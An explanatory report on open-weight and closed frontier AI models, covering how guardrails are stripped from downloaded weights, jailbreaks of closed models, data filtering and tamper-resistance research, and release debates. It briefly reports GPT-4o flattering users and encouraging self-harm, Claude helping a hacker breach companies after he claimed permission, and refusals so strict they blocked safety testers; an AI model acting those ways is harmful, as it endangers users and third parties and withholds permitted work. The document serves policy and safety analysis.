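# Open-weight and unrestricted frontier AI models: release decisions, secret development and the value of knowing about a risk

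## What separates open, closed, unrestricted and secret models?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a computer that holds the file can then turn a typed request into a reply. The most capable models, called frontier models, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research. Running a finished model costs far less, so it matters a great deal who has the file. Some developers put it on a public website for anyone to download. Others keep it and sell access to the model. Some models go only to approved customers or never leave the organisation that built them, and the public may not know they exist.

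### Weights, and what their holder can do

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model, if at all, only through a service the developer controls, such as a chat application or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model).

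Press coverage often calls open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, reserves the term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model. Hardly any prominent releases include both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the required account of training data. The missing data matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model. Licence terms are also a weak check on misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

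When someone sends a request to a hosted service, the company runs the model on its own computers and sends back a reply. The company can record the exchange, filter it, close the user's account, or replace the model with another version overnight. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the weights stay on the company's computers.

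Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own or rented hardware without the developer seeing any of it. They can fine-tune the model for any purpose and share the altered copy. A hospital can use it on patient records without sending them to another company. A researcher can examine the internal calculations behind an answer, which an API alone does not allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the main benefits of openness, along with competition and wider access for poorer countries. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights.

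In practice, hardware limits who can run the largest open models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that someone with only a home computer could not run a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The West Point article warns, however, that one operator with enough machines could host an altered copy and let anyone with an account use it. The two views are compatible, because few people can set up such a service even though many could use it.

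As of early December 2026, the strongest publicly available closed model is Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places Kimi about three months behind the closed frontier and Ergo about six, but cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open-weight development has also shifted towards China. On Lambert's timeline of key releases, every entry for 2023 comes from Meta or the French company Mistral, while every entry for 2026, up to August, comes from China.

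### Guardrails inside the model and around it

A guardrail is anything that limits harmful use of a model. Developers build some guardrails into the weights by training the model on examples until it tends to decline dangerous requests. Others sit outside the model, on the developer's computers. These include filters that check requests and replies, staff and software that look for patterns of misuse, and the power to ban an account.

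Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, to decline some requests. It also ran classifiers, which it describes as separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs), an older, less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they also caught harmless questions. It also kept business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

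What happens to a guardrail once the weights are public depends on whether it is separate from the model or trained into it. A filter is a separate program, so anyone running a downloaded model can leave it off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call disabling such tools "trivial", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same word. Trained-in refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. Tse and colleagues point out that even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals.

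An unrestricted model is one that runs without guardrails. Its developer may never have added any, somebody may have removed them, or the developer may have lifted them for chosen users. Nothing in that definition depends on whether the weights are public, so all four combinations exist:

| | With guardrails | Without guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as published: anyone can download it, and its training includes refusals | Altered copies of open models, with the refusals removed, which circulate on public websites |
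| **Closed** | Claude Fable 5.2: open to all users through Anthropic's services, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Claude Mythos 5.2: for approved organisations, with some of those safeguards lifted |

The two closed models in the table share one set of weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version. A model "without guardrails" can still have some safeguards. When Anthropic launched the earlier Mythos 5, it lifted the hacking safeguards for security teams. It planned a separate version for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the hacking ones.

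A test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, supports treating openness and restriction separately. *Guardrails Under Test* reports how 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, responded to requests for help with terrorism, based on nearly 2,500 graded replies. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest. Two models that had been deliberately modified to remove their refusals complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The sample included only four closed models, and each request was a single question with no second attempt. The ranking therefore describes models as their developers deliver them. It does not measure how well they resist someone determined to get around their refusals, which is where having the weights makes the most difference.

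### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer that runs the only copies of a model can change or withdraw it within hours. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version.

In a more drastic case, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that it says stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government could restrict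 the model after release because one company controlled access to it and could switch it off.

OpenAI cannot withdraw or correct every copy of gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. OpenAI could ask the site to remove the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a real obstacle for casual users. But removal doesn't affect copies already downloaded, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. If OpenAI released a corrected version, users could still keep the old one, and anyone who finds the flaw useful would have good reason to do so.

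Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot make an open model closed again. Waiting keeps both options available, which is a reason for care before publishing. It may still be the wrong choice, because it also postpones the benefits of release, and another developer may publish a similar model in the meantime.

Outsiders can still get a closed model if someone steals its weights. The thief would have the model without its external filters and could try to train away its refusals, as with a published model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but calls it doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

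### Four kinds of private development

Private development means building or using a model without releasing it. The word "secret" covers several situations that differ mainly in who outside the developer knows about the model. That determines who can oversee the work, by learning what the developer is building and acting on it.

The developer of an **announced but withheld** model tells the public that the model exists but restricts who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card, a document that reports a model's test results. In the card, Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for not making it generally available. Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access for defensive security work, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Everyone else had to rely largely on Anthropic's description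 of the model's abilities.

**Internal and unannounced.** The developer's staff use a model that the public has not heard of and may never hear of. Nearly every model passes through this stage. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an independent summary of that system card, dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026, some weeks before the announcement. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and refinement before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

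The stage causes more concern when it is long, or when the developer gives the model sensitive work such as AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that companies run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than their public ones, but describes this as speculative because outsiders have so little information. Regulators may know about a model that has not been announced. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites rules in California, New York and the European Union that require some reporting to regulators about internal use, and those reports need not be public.

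A government builds, commissions or uses a **classified** model, and secrecy law forbids the people who know about it from discussing it. The public may know that a programme exists without knowing what the model can do. Only officials, and sometimes legislators, with the right clearance can oversee it. Classification can also cover facts about a well-known commercial model. For example, an American executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models.

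The people who run a **covert** programme hide its existence from anyone with the authority or motive to stop it. A company might conceal a model from its own government, or a state might conceal one from other parties to a treaty. Overseers then have to detect the programme before they can supervise it. A programme can be classified at home and covert abroad if the country's own legislature supervises it but rival governments don't know it exists.

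### The questions at issue

A common argument for publishing weights, or at least for not worrying much about it, is that someone will build capable models in private anyway, so withholding them achieves little. This assumes that the people and states able to build such models would do so without help from published ones. Even if they would, withholding a model might delay them by a few months. That delay might make no difference, or it might give software companies time to repair the flaws that the model can find. Defenders and attackers both learn from an announcement like the one for Mythos Preview that a capability exists. How much a developer should say about a model it withholds therefore depends partly on whether knowing about a danger helps people reduce it or mainly shows others where to look.

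## Can guardrails survive the release of a model's weights?

Most of a closed model's guardrails run on the developer's own computers, so they don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The downloaded model still has two protections, which are its trained tendency to refuse some requests and any gaps in its knowledge. Research on safer open-weight models mostly aims to make one of these protections more durable.

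| Guardrail | On a hosted model | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | The company chooses its users and can shut out abusers | Gone, since nobody needs an account |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for misuse across many requests | Gone, since the developer sees no traffic |
| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and replies | Optional: whoever runs the model can leave them off |
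| Updates | The company replaces a flawed version for everyone | Optional: old copies go on working |
| Refusal training | The model tends to decline dangerous requests | Present at first, but cheap to remove |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the dangerous material | Present, and expensive to reverse, though a user can supply the material |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, likewise concludes that open weights leave developers with fewer safeguards. It singles out fields such as hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same skills.

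### Why refusals come off easily

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, when the developer trains it on trillions of tokens (fragments of words) from websites, books and code. Refusal training comes later and uses far less material. It teaches the model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Somebody who wants those answers therefore only has to reverse a fairly shallow change in the model's behaviour, rather than teach it chemistry or programming.

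The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes the head of an AI security company, who says removing a model's guardrails was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. With newer software, it can take a few minutes on a laptop with a price of about $400. Those figures apply to fairly small models, but a well-equipped group needs to alter a large model only once and can then share the result.

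Some people remove refusals for good reasons. Security researchers want a model that will discuss attacks, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of one removal tool also argued to NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Knowing these reasons doesn't help a hosting site distinguish a police trainer from someone planning an attack, because both download the same file.

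Casper and colleagues do not expect any technique to make guardrails permanent. They write that someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The realistic aim is to make this so much work that most people who would misuse the model give up or look elsewhere.

### How common modified models are

In late November 2025, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, told an audience that searching Hugging Face for either of two common labels turned up about 7,000 models that people had explicitly altered to lack safeguards (Casper, 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*).

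Other counts differ, partly because researchers count different things. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how models on the site descend from one another and from shared training data, which can catch altered models whose names don't show that they were altered. They found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000, or between 1% and 2%. Michigan Public's figure from May 2026 is over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024, but it covers only models altered with the most common removal method.

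The most detailed census is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese, collected 17,727 candidate pages and used GPT-5 to sort them. It judged 12,360 to be connected with removing guardrails. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models, 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary home hardware, and the rest were blends of several models or collections of training data. The 3,471 figure is a better guide than the total to how many distinct unrestricted models exist.

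It is growing quickly, though. People published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the process came into use, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new entries in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed close to half since. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than any special preference for Chinese ones.

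None of these counts measures use or harm. Many of the models are also weak by current standards. Of the entries 10a Labs found, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits a home computer. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects built on modified models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New projects began to multiply in mid-2025, when modified models became easier to install and several months before the number of models jumped. Easier installation therefore seems to have contributed more to the growth in projects than the number of models available.

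The copies also make removal harder. Other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, under separate accounts and on more than one site, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a hosting site could start with those accounts. One of the three and its 936 copies have disappeared from Hugging Face since the company collected its data.

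### A capable model that refused nothing

The counts concern models that somebody altered after release. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, studied the refusals a developer includes from the start. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI published in 2026, alongside leading closed models. The tasks covered offensive hacking and biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and SaferAI measured how well the models performed and whether they refused.

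According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on these tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Strong refusals can therefore block safety testers as well as other users.

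CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported similar but less extreme findings in July 2026. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. They blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did, and people running their own copy could get around them. SaferAI's "none" therefore applies to the tasks SaferAI tested, and the model can still refuse other questions. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also got past the safeguards of Z.AI's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

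Openness is only partly to blame for this. OpenAI trained refusals into gpt-oss before publishing it, and the open-weight Falcon3 was among the safest models in the terrorism test described earlier. Z.AI could have done more, and it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although it contributed to the open-weight risk framework by Tse and colleagues. Stronger refusals would have deterred casual users but done little against a well-equipped group able to remove them.

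The guardrails on closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (wordings that defeat a model's refusals on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these models are closed, xAI and Google can patch them for every user.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If refusals are easy to strip because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep that knowledge out by removing dangerous material from the training text before training starts. A model never trained on text about how to make a pathogen more dangerous has nothing on the subject to reveal when its refusals are gone. The developer has to do this early because knowledge is hard to remove from a model after pretraining.

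The best-known trial of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. Their filter first flagged suspicious documents with a keyword search, then used a trained classifier to decide which to remove. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered, and tested them on questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject.

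The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining through 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The attack used 300 million tokens of relevant text, about as much as two thousand long books. Casper estimates that this is about a tenfold improvement over earlier methods, which all work on a model after pretraining. An attacker also has to find all that text and know that it is the right text, which is an obstacle for an amateur but much less of one for a state weapons programme that already employs experts.

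Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. But the filter also threw out many harmless documents, and a biologist using such a model for legitimate work near the excluded topics would presumably notice the gaps.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool fetched it. The model lacks the facts but can still read and reason about them. This weakness matters more now that people commonly run models as agents with web access. Filtering therefore protects best when the dangerous information is hard to find elsewhere.

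Other results have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found one version of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, and they suspect that success depends on details of the method that developers seldom publish. In the studies they review, the effects of filtering last best when it removes a whole domain of science or engineering. Filtering does not durably prevent simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or keep a model from learning about narrow scientific topics.

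It is also uncertain whether the method works on frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip past the filter might be enough to teach them what it was meant to remove. These models may also infer a missing fact from harmless ones. And a developer may discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it could mean starting again. Few companies would accept that expense while competing to release first.

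### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Much of the knowledge that makes biology dangerous consists of facts about particular organisms and written accounts of laboratory experience, and a good deal of it sits in a recognisable body of specialist writing. A developer can remove that writing from the training data and still sell a model that drafts contracts, writes software and explains photosynthesis. The model is less useful to biologists, but most customers don't notice the difference.

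Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code closely, work out what it will do with input its author didn't expect, and test the guess. A programmer fixing a bug does the same. Filtering hacking manuals and collections of ready-made attacks out of the training data might slow a beginner, but a model that is good at writing and repairing software could still work out many of the same attacks. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove so much code that the model became useless for programming, one of the main uses people pay for.

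CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reflects this overlap, since it groups software engineering and hacking tasks together as "coding". Casper and colleagues list the entanglement of offensive hacking with defensive security among the open questions in research on filtering.

A company that keeps its weights private can leave a model's hacking ability in place and control who uses it, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. This works reasonably well for skills that are dangerous only in the wrong hands, but a developer that publishes the weights loses that control. So the prospects for a safe open release are worse for hacking than for biology, regardless of how much harm each could do.

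### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also accept that the model may know dangerous things and try to make its safeguards hard to remove by retraining. Usually, during training, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, measures how far the attempt gets, and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt gets less far. After many rounds, ordinary fine-tuning should make slow progress towards the harmful behaviour. In a related approach, called unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to lose selected knowledge, in the hope that it will not come back.

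In tests, these methods have resisted hostile fine-tuning poorly. Casper, who has worked on them, said in the same talk that the best usually withstand a few dozen steps, or "maybe a couple hundred at best". Ordinary fine-tuning jobs often run longer. The delay might stop someone experimenting for an afternoon, but it would hardly hinder anyone willing to rent a computer and keep training.

Guardrails are hard to preserve partly because developers want open models to be easy to retrain. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records and an attacker who adapts it to weapons work both use fine-tuning, so a defence that blocks the attacker is likely to hinder the hospital too. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say they think it is far too early to give up on research into such defences and want more investment in it, though they report researchers' complaints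 that some methods weaken useful abilities and some are too easy to get around. Casper is also hopeful, but described progress so far as very limited. Developers can prepare only for the attacks they have thought of, while an attacker with the weights can try as many variations as they like in private.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Modular training lies between filtering and unlearning. The developer keeps the dangerous material in the training data but lets it change only a reserved set of weights, while the rest of the data changes the other weights. Deleting the reserved weights after training should remove most of the dangerous knowledge. In principle, one training run could produce both a full model for approved laboratories and a reduced one for public release, whereas filtering would require the developer to train two models.

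Researchers working with Anthropic tried a form of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the knowledge to remove. They mainly studied labelling mistakes, since no filter catches everything. When some biology articles were mislabelled, their method removed more biology than plain filtering did for a given loss of other knowledge. One likely reason is that once part of the model specialises in biology, the mislabelled articles tend to draw on that part too. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method.

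Seven times a small number may still be small, and a model trained on Wikipedia is far from a frontier model. As with filtering, a user could also give the model the missing information. Hacking is again difficult to isolate, because ordinary programming relies on the same skill throughout the model. The method looks most promising where filtering already works fairly well, and its main benefit there would be to make labeling mistakes less harmful.

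### Testing a model as an attacker would have it

No guardrail in the weights is secure against a determined group, so a developer deciding whether to publish them needs to know what the model can do after someone has tampered with it. Casper and colleagues argue for testing this by giving testers the weights and having them try to elicit the most harmful behavior they can.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss. According to Özcan and colleagues, the company delayed the model in July 2025, fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. The precaution was sensible, because hundreds of versions without guardrails appeared after the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without reporting comparable tests.

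OpenAI's standard was marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts over time and that the company sets it without outside oversight. Each strong open-weight model raises the baseline for the next, so every release in a series could pass the test while the total danger grew considerably. The standard also makes a developer's decision depend on what its competitors have published or are about to publish.

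## Will capable models be built whatever anyone publishes?

The argument that someone will build capable models anyway has four premises:

- Other people can build a comparable model without this developer's help.
- Some of those people would misuse it.
- Withholding the model therefore deprives only those who would have used it well.
- If the other builder works in secret, the public won't even know what such models can do.

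Proponents conclude that a developer gains little safety by withholding a model and may lose some. How plausible this is depends on who else they expect to build one, and they have at least three candidates in mind.

Often a rival company will soon publish a similar model. If so, withholding a model delays public access to its capabilities only by the months until the rival's release. This assumes that the rival is willing to publish such a model as well as able to build it.

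Some people who argue that capable models will be built anyway are thinking of a state, which could build one secretly, as governments have done with earlier weapons. Withholding weights would not stop such a state, because it does not need them. But the state would also have little reason to share its model with criminals, so a secret programme would not make the capability available to everyone.

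The remaining version of the argument is that if models are restricted, only outlaws will have them, which resembles a slogan against gun control. Law-abiding users would respect the restrictions, while criminals would steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. This could be true even if nobody built another model.

Evidence that a company will publish within months is of little use for judging whether a state has a secret programme, or the other way round, though people often treat these as the same question.

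### GPT-2 and its replications

OpenAI, then a small laboratory, faced the argument in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt with a page of fairly coherent prose, usually after a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

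The company knew that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It expected that withholding the model would initially limit how many organisations could do so, and would give people more time to discuss the consequences. In May it settled on a staged release and published a larger version, followed by another in August and the full model in November.

Other groups quickly reproduced GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them, and none had published a full-size version. Later that month, a team at Brown University published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done the work, using about $50,000 of computing. The team argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written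 text.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a replica and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. In *Addendum*, a note evaluating his model, he conceded that it might not be much use for generating text. He still worried that somebody could use it to build a better model more quickly.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models without a release. By then, other developers had published larger models.

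Other groups were able to build GPT-2, as expected, but this did not mean they would publish it. More than five groups had replicated the model before anyone published a full-size version, which OpenAI counted as evidence that coordination is "difficult, but possible".

It is harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because there seems to have been little to prevent. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. OpenAI found some people discussing misuse, apparently prompted by the press coverage, but they showed little technical understanding. It could not observe state-backed groups in the same way. It concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills and resources, which fits the argument that a determined state would not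 be delayed.

### EleutherAI's case for release

In July 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, and publish the result. He now supported release. He told VentureBeat that the spread of such models was part of an inevitable trend that his group's decision would not "meaningfully" derail. According to InfoQ (2021), he posted a fuller justification on the group's blog in response to concerns about misuse of its models.

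In that post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI argued that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 when it published the paper describing the model. The paper showed that building such a model was fairly simple, so anyone with enough money could then build one. OpenAI had estimated its lead over replications at about six months at best. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm. Since those actors would be the hardest to stop, EleutherAI called keeping the technology from them "futile". Releasing a large model would at least let researchers without much money study its internals.

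EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might do. People who later used its argument sometimes leave out this limit. EleutherAI argued for publishing a GPT-3 equivalent partly because GPT-3 had already been in use without catastrophe. GPT-3's record is a weaker precedent for publishing the most capable model yet built.

EleutherAI offered no measurements for either of its 99% figures. The claim about the worst 1% is plausible for propaganda, where a state can outspend everyone else, but less so for fraud or hacking, where many minor criminals can together do a lot of damage. EleutherAI also exaggerated when it wrote that if volunteers could build such a model, "just about anyone can". By its own history, its largest model of the period came out in early 2022, about a year and a half after the group formed. The model had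 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Large companies moved faster.

The claim about the paper also depended on replication being cheap. If a replica costs $50,000, knowing that the model is possible is most of what a follower needs. But a frontier model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most people who learn that one is possible still can't build it. Prices do fall, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20. A capability may therefore reach nearly everyone eventually, but years after the first few developers have it.

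### The argument in 2026

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed and also called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren noted that on structured security tasks Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model published in late January, competed with closed models only one to two months older, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

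Uren's most vivid example is a hacker who used the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help break into at least 14 companies. He was careless, editing his CV on a server he was using for the attacks, and his instructions were often vague, but Claude filled in the technical steps. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security, and they flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren believes the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine.

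This case is good evidence that guardrails on a hosted model can fail, but it does not suggest that withholding access deprives only well-meaning people. The hacker apparently lacked the skill to do the work himself, so he gained a great deal from access to the models. If the developers had limited hacking help to vetted users, he would have been among those shut out.

Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, mainly by improving the security of public and private computer systems, and expects this to be "a heavy lift". But if the repairs will take a long time, delaying the spread of such models would allow more of them to be finished first, even if the models will spread eventually.

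The marginal-risk standard that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss-120b is a narrower form of this argument, based on others *already* having the capability. In the company's tests, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A developer can check before release whether others already have a capability, but can only forecast whether they soon will. However, Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available.

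Some advocates of openness object to the rule that open models should be released only when they are behind the best closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier. The commentary argues that if every developer follows that rule, users of the best models will always depend on a few companies. This argument supports publishing even when nobody else is about to, so it has to rest on the benefits of openness rather than on the model being built anyway.

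### Someone having it and everyone having it

Whether withholding a model achieves anything depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this mathematically, treating well-resourced attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders as separate groups. While a developer withholds a model, members of each group may build or steal an adequate substitute, or wait for another company to release one.

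Suppose a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that a member of the group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to someone who has nothing comparable, immediate release raises the group's expected capability at that date by

q × e^(−λt).

A release adds less for groups that can find a substitute faster. Commey's illustrative rates of finding one are 0.95 a year for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, then after one year release adds 39% of the model's full value for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no way to get a substitute, so they gain nearly 100%.

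These figures partly support the "only outlaws" version. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may wait longer for a comparable model than a criminal organisation does, in which case withholding hurts the defender more. But withholding also stops opportunists, who would gain most from release. A developer has to estimate how much harm opportunists would do, and can't determine that from how quickly the best-equipped attackers would get a comparable model.

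If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding the weights does not reduce that state's capability. This is the strongest case for the "built anyway" argument, but Commey shows that the decision still depends on whether the help to defenders and other benefits of release outweigh the added opportunistic misuse and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights.

Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with default safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31%, keeping the model under controlled access in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities that each policy is right, because they depend on assumed ranges for rates that nobody has measured. Narrowing or widening those ranges moved the share for controlled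 access between 8% and 32%.

### What a delay is worth

Delay is useful if somebody uses the time. In Commey's model, defenders with early access to an AI model benefit fully only if they put protections in place before its public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time. Extending it forever would barely help, because attackers would usually still find a substitute first. In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months and attackers about 13, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time.

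OpenAI's nine-month delay produced some useful research but no strong defence. The company shared the larger GPT-2 models with outside researchers, published samples of their output and built a detector. The detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered this too low to rely on the detector alone.

A leak may also shorten the delay a developer planned. Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them after 12 days.

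The delay also depends on what developers publish. The Brown students adapted code from Grover, a similar model whose developers had held back its largest versions, and could reuse most of its settings. A cautious group's partial release made it easier for someone else to release a model in full. Leahy had a similar worry about shortcuts. A developer that publishes strong weights gives rivals a starting point, so if it argues that a rival will build a similar model anyway, it can't treat the date as fixed.

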